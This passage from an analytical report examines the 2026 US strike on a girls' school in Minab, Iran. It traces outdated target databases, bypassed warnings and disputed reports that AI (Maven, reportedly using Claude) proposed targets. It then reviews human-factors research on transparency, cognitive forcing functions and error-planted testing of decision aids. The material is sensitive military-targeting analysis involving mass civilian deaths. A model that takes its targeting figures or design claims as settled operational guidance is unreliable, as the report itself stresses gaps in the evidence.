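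The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reached a more severe conclusion in September. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press story, reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and that the missiles had not strayed from the base next door. This fits the explanation that the weapons worked properly but dated intelligence misidentified the building. The mission's report is not legally binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected it.

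According to the account of the UN report in *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters story published by Ynetnews, the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did too little to verify it. This detail fits less well with most other reporting, which describes an old entry for a naval facility and mentions no commander. Both accounts could be true, but a tip about someone's whereabouts would normally be recent, so an ageing database would not explain why it was wrong.

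Counts of the dead range from at least 156, the UN mission's figure, to 182. Airwars lists at least 157 killed and 95 wounded at the school and an adjacent pharmacy. Iranian state media gave 168. The Associated Press treats that number as the total, but Cohen's July story for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, reports 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 in all. In OHCHR's *UN High Commisisoner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement* (2026), the UN human rights chief described a reported 168 pupils, teachers, staff and others, which suggests that 168 is the total. Tehran claimed more than 175, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Iran controls foreign journalists' access, and the news agency AFP could not reach the site to check the toll, according to Space War's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026).

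### A note outside the target database

Warnings can go unused in different ways that call for different remedies. A warning is missing if somebody has recorded the relevant fact but the decision-maker cannot see it. It is shown if it appears on their screen, whether or not they notice it. It is overridden if they read it and go ahead anyway. The green text on the McCain's consoles was a shown warning that nobody noticed. The reporting on Minab describes one missing warning and others that commanders apparently overrode.

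The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report on what investigators found. An analyst noticed that the site in Minab had changed and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. That tool had no link to the official database from which the US military develops targets, so the note never reached a commander. Others reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry, which still described a naval facility.

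The database at the centre of this, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. Some target data was already 10 or 20 years out of date in Syria in the mid-2010s.

Anyone could have found the same fact online. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* shows that the school had a website and had been online for years. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, adds that the school appeared in Iranian business listings and that satellite images revealed new walls and a separate entrance. According to The Decoder, the New York Times found that the military had used seven-year-old imagery. That imagery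 would date from about the time of the analyst's note, and it is unclear whether it already showed the new walls and entrance.

A clearer screen could not have supplied this fact by itself, because software can display only what is in the data it draws on. Better transparency would have helped only after somebody had connected the two systems. The screen could then have shown a short, specific line that was easy to check, such as "2019 analyst note: site has changed, unresolved". The harbour operator with a month-old register of friendly vessels has a milder version of the same problem. An operator who sees the register's date knows to be careful, but still can't tell which boat is missing from it.

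### Warnings that commanders bypassed

According to Cohen, the military's databases contained warnings that the intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly outdated, but senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved strikes anyway, including the one on the school. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the mistake.

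It is unclear from the report what "bypassed" means here. A commander may have read a warning beside the entry for this building and approved the strike anyway, which would be an override in the full sense. Or somebody may have waived the warnings for a whole list at once, in which case the commander who approved this strike may never have seen one. One person's override would then have removed the warning for everyone after them, much as caveats get dropped when information passes up a staff.

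A warning that data is old is also easy to dismiss, because old data is so often harmless. In an invented example, a target list has 1,000 buildings, 5 of which have become civilian, and 600 entries, including those 5, carry the warning "data out of date". Analysts have also noted a change of use at 10 of the 600, including 4 of the 5 civilian buildings.

| What the commander sees | Buildings | Now civilian | Share now civilian |
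|---|---|---|---|
| Age warning, with analysts' notes not linked | 600 | 5 | 0.8% |
| Age warning and a note of changed use | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Age warning and no note | 590 | 1 | 0.2% |

Without the notes, a commander who ignores every age warning is right more than 99 percent of the time, and will probably come to regard the warning as noise. The notes narrow the buildings of concern to ten. If a check takes 20 minutes, one analyst could check those ten in under three and a half hours, whereas checking all 600 would take 200 hours. The vague age warning may have been easier to bypass because the specific note was in another system.

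That does not make ignoring the vague warning reasonable. Under the earlier formula for accepting advice, a commander could approve those 600 targets unchecked only if wrongly striking a civilian building did less than 119 times as much harm as sparing a military one. Few people would put the harm of killing a school full of children below that figure, especially when the military building would probably still be there the next day. Twenty-five analysts could also do the 200 hours of work in a single eight-hour shift.

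Better transparency might have made the warnings harder to dismiss by showing the age of each entry and ranking the entries by how likely they were to be wrong, but it could not have forced anyone to act on them. The experiments on confidence labels showed that people may reject right and wrong advice alike after a general warning. Commanders under orders to produce targets also have a strong reason to ignore warnings altogether.

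Displaying a warning makes it harder for a commander to claim later not to have known about a risk. The UN mission concluded that US forces acted recklessly, meaning that they directed the strikes at the school while aware of a substantial risk that it was a civilian building. CNN's account would support this if the commanders had read the warnings. However, knowing that much of a list is out of date is weaker evidence of such awareness than knowing that a specific entry is doubtful, and lawyers could argue about which the commanders knew.

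### Review that depended on somebody asking for it

The building would normally have faced several checks. Albergotti's sources describe it as a "deliberate" target, meaning one that planners select in advance. It probably came from a list that US Central Command (CENTCOM) had maintained for decades under the scrutiny of military lawyers. Human reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed an anomaly, common practice was to use computer vision to compare old and new satellite images of the target.

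The comparison was the step most likely to reveal the new walls and entrance, but reviewers would request it only if they already suspected a problem, and an outdated file gave them little reason to suspect one. It is unclear whether anyone requested it in this case.

A further, optional check called target vetting tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a new campaign. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether the review included vetting.

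Staff shortages probably weakened these checks. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, called targeting a "moribund" career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and recalled that he could barely find people for targeting posts in 2017. Amnesty International USA criticised the Pentagon for slashing its civilian harm reduction programmes in 2025. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI was also short-staffed, with 3 of its 10 posts filled by February 2026. That office does not approve targets, so its vacancies reflect the Pentagon's priorities but are unlikely to have caused the strike.

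Transparency could have helped a little here. If the screen had shown "Vetting: not requested", a commander would at least have known that nobody had tested the intelligence, though the label could not have provided the analysts needed to test it.

The role of speed in the strike is harder to assess. Critics told a September hearing in Washington that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In this case, though, the target was a fixed building, and the United States and Israel chose when the war would start. The US military had seven years to resolve the analyst's note, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. The hurry that CNN's sources describe came from the number of targets commanders wanted to hit on the first day. They could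 have avoided it by striking fewer buildings that morning or by checking the list earlier, and a better display would have done little to reduce it.

The military was also slow to learn from the mistake. Cohen reports that analysts completed the first two stages of damage assessment within a week, and that these pointed to US responsibility. By early July, commanders had still not ordered the third stage, a full review of the intelligence. CENTCOM had also restricted the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers, although commanders still striking Iran could have used the interviews to avoid similar errors. A US official replied that the independent investigation replaced the third stage and that the two could not run together, but one of CNN's sources disagreed. Either way, staffs kept using the same databases for months without a full account of how they had failed.

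### Did people or AI make the mistake?

The Decoder reports that Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and many critics initially blamed AI for the strike. Later reports disagree about AI's role. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation from September. The headline goes further than the findings, which include overreliance on AI as one of several causes.

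| Account | Sources | Main causes | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albergotti, for Semafor, March | Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign | Analysts missed changes in images and public information, or did not record them | Not to blame, and might have caught the error |
| The Decoder, on the Los Angeles Times | Findings from the inquiry | An unlinked note and databases that did not communicate | Proposed as a remedy |
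| Cohen, for CNN, July | Three people familiar with the matter | Outdated intelligence and bypassed warnings | Not mentioned |
| Erfan, on Bloomberg, September | Officials involved in the inquiry | Flawed intelligence, old images and staff cuts | Overreliance contributed |

These accounts are more compatible than their headlines suggest. The building's entry predated the use of language models in Maven by years, so AI did not create the original error. The officials Bloomberg cited apparently made a different claim, that the military relied on an AI system for work that had once taken human analysts hours. If so, people introduced the mistake and automation removed a chance to catch it, as research on automation would predict.

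None of the accounts establishes whether Maven identified this building as a target on the day of the strike or planners took it directly from their old list. Albergotti reports that the military mostly used AI for unknown or moving targets, which makes the old list the more likely source. In June, Amnesty International USA complained that the public still knew nothing more about AI's possible role, and that even Anthropic's chief executive had said he did not know whether or how the company's software had helped to select targets.

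Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than human reviewers. That is plausible for a program with current satellite images and internet access. A program that looked only at the official database would have repeated the wrong entry and probably worded it more confidently.

### What changed in Maven

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System since the strike, according to *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's September reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more open-source information about civilian activity near targets and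 strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

The flags address the gap in the old procedure because the software now looks for problems without a reviewer having to suspect them first. They should also be more useful than a general warning about age, because a flag such as "Business listing shows a school at this address" gives an officer a claim to check, as the 2019 note would have done. Some targeting experts had proposed this kind of cross-check against public services such as Google Maps.

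How well Maven's flagging works will depend on numbers that the Pentagon has not published. If a list of 1,000 targets includes 5 civilian buildings, and Maven flags 4 of them along with 5 percent of the military targets, officers will receive about 54 flags, of which about 50 are false alarms. A few analysts could check these in a morning, but a commander in a hurry could easily bypass them. An adversary such as Iran could also add false alarms by listing a base as a school.

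Maven also cannot correct the official database, MIDB. If an analyst follows up a flag, finds a school and takes it off the day's target list, MIDB will still list the building as a naval facility unless somebody also changes the entry there. The next planner who uses MIDB, perhaps with different software, will find the building listed as a target. The analyst's finding, like the 2019 note, would be recorded only in a tool that doesn't feed into the official database.

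## Which designs, training and rules make transparency work?

Engineers and administrators have to link databases so that an analyst's note reaches the target list. Researchers have mostly tested ways to get people to use information once it is on the screen. Few of these trials involved military staffs, and one of the most useful is thirty years old.

### The Navy's prototype after the Vincennes

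A congressional investigation suggested that stress might have contributed to the Vincennes shootdown, and the US Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the programme's prototype display.

Researchers first tested experienced officers on simulated missions close to shore, using their existing equipment. Many of their mistakes resembled those made aboard the Vincennes. Officers confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, or misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Some kept their first judgement of a threat for the whole scenario, whatever they learned later.

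The designers left the deciding to the captain and the tactical action officer, who work as a pair. Their software mostly rearranged data that the ship's computers already held. Four of its features matter for transparency:

- An arrow beside each altitude reading shows whether the aircraft is climbing, level or descending.
- A side view plots an aircraft's height and distance, and replays its path whenever somebody selects it.
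- Alerts carry their age instead of a clock time, because officers want to know how old a warning is.
- A panel called "basis for assessment" lists the evidence for and against the current threat label, what is unknown, and what a reader has to assume in order to accept the label.

For the lorry beside the wood, such a panel might list the long tube as evidence for "launcher" and a nearby timber yard as evidence against it. It might also state the assumption that the lorry hasn't moved since 06:00. A neural network can't fill in the panel by itself, because a heat map is not a list of evidence. Analysts would have to draw the entries from other sensors and reports, which would also make the entries a more independent check on the label.

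Eight expert teams each played four peacekeeping scenarios with many ambiguous aircraft and little time, two with an early version of the prototype beside their usual screens and two without it. With the prototype, teams identified more of the contacts that independent experts considered critical, at least in the early and middle parts of a scenario. They were also more likely to defend the ship in time against an imminent threat. They did not warn more aircraft or aim fire-control radars at more of them, so the gain did not come from treating everything as hostile.

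In about 20 percent of their messages, the teams were trying to clarify something already reported. With the prototype, fewer of these messages were about speed, altitude or electronic signals, which it displayed. Questions about an aircraft's location did not become less common, because the designers had not linked the prototype to the ship's map. The next version put both on one display. Van de Merwe and colleagues similarly found, more generally, that the effects of transparency varied with how far designers had built the information into the main task display. The nuclear crews who missed plant deviations had separate displays for the agent.

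The trial has two large gaps. It tested the package only as a whole, so the results don't show how much each panel contributed. It also measured only threats found and defensive actions taken, so the evidence that the package would prevent an attack on an airliner is the officers' own opinion. They rated the "basis for assessment" panel highly for this purpose, especially when data conflicted and they had time to read it, but they used the quicker graphical panels more often.

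The evidence for showing the age of data is also indirect. Officers found the alerts list harder to use than some other panels, and "1 hour" on its own had confused people in the RoboLeader experiments. "Report is 1 hour old" takes only slightly more space and would be much harder to misread.

### Letting operators choose how much to see

If a fuller display sometimes distracts people, designers could let operators open it when they need it. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in their two 2025 vehicle studies, with a program that was right 80 percent of the time. In one block of the first study, 73 students chose between the basic and fuller displays before each mission. In the second study, 88 students started with the basic display and could click a button to open the fuller one.

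Students used the fuller display on 39 percent of missions in the first study and 43 percent in the second, although opening it took no extra time. Twelve students in the first study and 21 in the second never opened it. Letting students choose did not make their decisions more accurate than giving them a fixed display, whether basic or full.

Students sensibly tended to want the fuller display on harder missions. The missions on which they wanted it had an average difficulty rating of 5.5 out of 10, against 3.9 for the others. But a mission's difficulty is a poor guide to whether the software has made a mistake. A program can overlook a rain symbol on a mission that looks easy, where the operator has little reason to open the fuller display. Students also opened it about as often on low-risk missions (37 percent) as on high-risk ones (40 percent), even though mistakes on high-risk missions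 cost them more of their bonus.

This was a weak test of letting users choose, because the fixed fuller display did not clearly beat the basic one in these studies. When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled their six experiments, the fuller display raised the hit rate but not the correct rejection rate, so a button that opens such a display is unlikely to help users catch many bad plans. A short warning that appears automatically is a safer default for anything a commander must not miss.

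### Deciding before the advice appears

Another remedy is a "cognitive forcing function", a design that makes people think about a problem before they can accept an answer, for example by asking for their own decision first or by making them wait for the advice.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested forcing designs on 199 people who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others used one of the forcing designs.

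| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice with explanation | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing people to think cut misuse by a quarter, but people who never saw the AI's wrong advice still did much better on the same meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72 to 67 percent on the meals where the AI was right, which cancelled most of the benefit. This trade-off would suit a commander who worries more about striking the wrong target than about delay.

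*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) summarises earlier work as finding that users gave the lowest ratings to the forcing designs that worked best. The pooled ratings in the meal experiment differ less than that suggests. People's average rating of their willingness to use the system often was 3.62 out of 5 with forcing and 3.78 without. The difference was not significant, though people did find the forcing designs more complex. More worryingly, people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

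Making a judgement before receiving advice does not always protect people from bad advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 135 people saw a rapid series of images marked with enemy or civilian symbols, then tried to recall which symbol had marked one of them. Their first answers were right 72.1 percent of the time. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed 58.3 percent of their answers and their accuracy fell to 53.8 percent. If their first answers in these cases were as accurate as usual, they must have abandoned about half of the right ones.

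*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite in ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When AI advice contradicted people's first judgement, they adopted it in only 34 percent of the cases where it was right, and resisted it in 80 percent of the cases where it was wrong. The results probably differ because Holbrook and colleagues' participants relied on a fleeting, uncertain memory of a symbol they could not see again, whereas a dermatologist can look again at the lesion. Making a judgement before seeing the AI's advice should therefore help most when the picture or report stays on the screen.

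Berger and colleagues propose a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately and the AI gives no advice. If they agree, their shared judgment is the decision. Otherwise, a second person breaks the tie. In calculations based on decisions people had already made, this method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people AI advice. It needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the task.

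The method has a serious flaw when used for strikes. It was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The AI was right 77 percent of the time, so on these figures the method is better than advice only if accepting a wrong answer does less than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A staff could keep the separate judgements but change the last step, holding fire after a disagreement until somebody has checked the target, though this version is untested.

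People need a way to say that they don't know, whether they judge before or after seeing the AI's advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people withheld judgement in 35 percent of cases without AI advice and 1 percent with it. Paying for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7 percent. On a military staff, "I don't know" prompts somebody to order another drone pass, so a form that asks for a first judgement should offer it as an answer.

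The added time depends on how much the person has to do first. Battle managers needed 19 minutes for a plan that software produced in under a minute, so asking them to write their own plan first would use up nearly all the time saved. A narrower prompt may be enough. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gave 214 people AI-generated plans for pieces of writing. Prompting them to examine a plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to their mental load. Combining several prompts may have been useless or even harmful. Writing is very different from targeting, but the result gives some support to the list of assumptions in the TADMUS panel.

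Two other studies suggest that extra steps can backfire. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), people answered questions and then saw a language model's advice with one of three interventions meant to help them use it well. The interventions reduced over-reliance but generally did not help people rely on the advice when they should, and in some settings people became more confident after relying on it wrongly. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people who had to correct the AI errors they flagged became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. If an officer must fill in a form to reject a target but can accept it with one click, the officer has a reason to accept. The staff still needs the correction in its database, but the software can draft it from what the officer has already clicked.

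### Practice, and knowing where the software fails

Talone (2019), in *The Effect of Reliability Information and Risk on Appropriate Reliance*, found that a simple briefing on what affects a robot's reliability helped people judge when to rely on it. In a virtual-reality search operation, participants guarded the perimeter while a robot looked for target objects inside. The robot was 90 percent reliable in some surroundings and 10 percent reliable in others. Compared with participants given minimal information, those who learned which factors caused the change relied on the robot more when it was performing well and less when it was performing badly. Raising the consequences of a missed object made no difference.

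These participants were told about the robot's failures rather than practising with them. The contrast was also extreme, because nobody should follow a robot that is wrong nine times in ten. As with confidence labels, briefing users that the ranking ignores weather should help most if the ranking is usually wrong in fog.

An unexpected result in the second 2025 vehicle study suggests that people need time to learn how to read a transparent display. During the first 50 missions, students with the fuller display were no better at telling right advice from wrong than those with the basic one. Among students who used these displays in the last 50, those with the fuller display were clearly better, although the comparison is between separate groups of about 30. All the students received feedback after every mission, as in Tatasciore and colleagues' design. An officer whose targets go into a damage-assessment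 queue gets no such feedback, which is an argument for providing it in training.

The National Academies recommend training people and AI systems together as a unit, in simulations that include disturbances, rare cases and new events. They also see a use for briefings and after-action reviews, when people's workload is lighter. The committee presents these reasonable proposals as subjects for research and calls for considerable work to find out which methods are effective. The Navy had reached a similar point with its TADMUS program, which studied training and displays separately for seven years and then spent two more on how to combine them.

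An after-action review could also test a team's shared mental model with little extra work. The instructor replays a situation from the exercise, hides the software's recommendation and asks each member to predict it. Comparing the predictions with the actual recommendation shows who has misunderstood the program, and the next briefing can address any mistake that everyone made.

### What the rules ask for

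Military rules on AI mostly say that people should be able to understand it, but not how to check that they do. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires the interface to be "readily understandable" to trained operators. NATO's 2021 principles call for AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent". JSP 936, issued by Britain's Ministry of Defence in 2024, implements a principle that the relevant people must have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs. Governments revise such documents, so a contract should name the edition it relies on.

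The directive also leaves out much of the software that staffs use. It defines an autonomous weapon as a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", which Hepworth and colleagues report is the most commonly cited definition. A program that ranks targets for an officer to approve doesn't fit that definition, even if the officer knows little about the ranking. National policies on responsible AI are broader. Hepworth and colleagues find that these policies generally include traceability and explainability among the qualities systems should have. They also note that the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

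Some of this is easy to test. To check traceability, an inspector can pick a decision from last month's exercise and ask the staff to reproduce the documents, model version and screen behind it. Fogarty could not reproduce the captain's display on the Vincennes. An inspector can also confirm from training records who was trained, although the records won't show what anyone learned.

Two inspectors could disagree in good faith about whether the same screen is "appropriately understandable", and a supplier could satisfy either of them with a survey in which operators report that they understand the system well. The general wording will last longer than a list of particular icons, which would be out of date within a year, but it needs a test that measures what operators do. That test could be based on the definition used in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026): the ability to distinguish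 right advice from wrong and to act on the difference.

### Testing an interface with planted errors

*Decisions, Decisions ... and Even More Decisions* (Salmon, Stanton and colleagues, 2010) reports on a field trial of a digital planning system for land forces, and notes that people often claim, without proper scientific testing, that such systems bring faster and better decisions. A buyer can test a system as laboratories already do, by planting wrong recommendations among right ones and counting how many of each the officers accept.

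The 2025 vehicle studies are a good model for this. Tatasciore and colleagues made the program give wrong advice on 20 percent of missions. As in their earlier work, they also added harmless mistakes to some of its correct advice, this time 10 percent. They told participants that the program was highly reliable but imperfect, without saying how often it would fail. A military version should add errors seen in operations, such as an expired database entry, a frozen video feed or a weapon unsuited to the weather.

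The error rate is harder to choose. If the real software is wrong 5 percent of the time, a test with 20 percent errors keeps officers more alert than they would be on duty and makes the display look better than it is. But a realistic rate requires many more cases to measure how often officers catch errors. With 10 planted errors, a measured catch rate of 70 percent has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. With 100, the margin is about 9 points, or somewhat more because officers differ. Including 100 errors at a 5 percent rate takes 2,000 recommendations, or 100 for each of 20 officers.

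*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) counts hits, correct rejections, misuse and disuse separately, though it uses other names for them. The table applies these four counts to two invented displays for the same software. The last column shows what would happen if the staff accepted every recommendation. The cost counts each accepted wrong recommendation as 20 and each rejected right one as 1.

| | Display A | Display B | Accept everything |
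|---|---|---|---|
| Officers' rating, out of 5 | 4.4 | 3.8 | – |
| Wrong recommendations caught, of 100 | 40 | 75 | 0 |
| Right recommendations rejected, of 1,900 | 57 | 133 | 0 |
| Decisions that are correct | 94.2% | 92.1% | 95.0% |
| Cost | 1,257 | 633 | 2,000 |

A buyer who judged by the officers' satisfaction or by overall accuracy would choose Display A. Judging by accuracy alone, the buyer might even conclude that the officers should stop checking recommendations. At these weights, Display B's errors do half as much harm as A's, and B remains the better choice as long as accepting a wrong recommendation is more than about 2.2 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. Commanders should settle that ratio before the trial, because afterwards they may be tempted to pick one that suits the product they favour. The contract can then state a pass mark, such as catching at least 70 of the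 100 planted errors while rejecting no more than 150 right recommendations.

The test should also cover the whole staff, since caveats can be lost between the analyst and the commander. The organisers could put "picture six hours old" on the analyst's screen, have the staff process the target as usual and, before the commander approves the strike, ask the commander how old the picture is. If the commander can't answer, the organisers can check each person's screen and notes to find where the caveat was lost, then decide whether to change the display, the briefing format or the order that says who must pass on caveats.

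A software update can change which errors the program makes, so a passing result applies only to the version tested. An officer who spends two minutes on each recommendation can review 100 in about three hours and twenty minutes, which is short enough to repeat the test after each major update.
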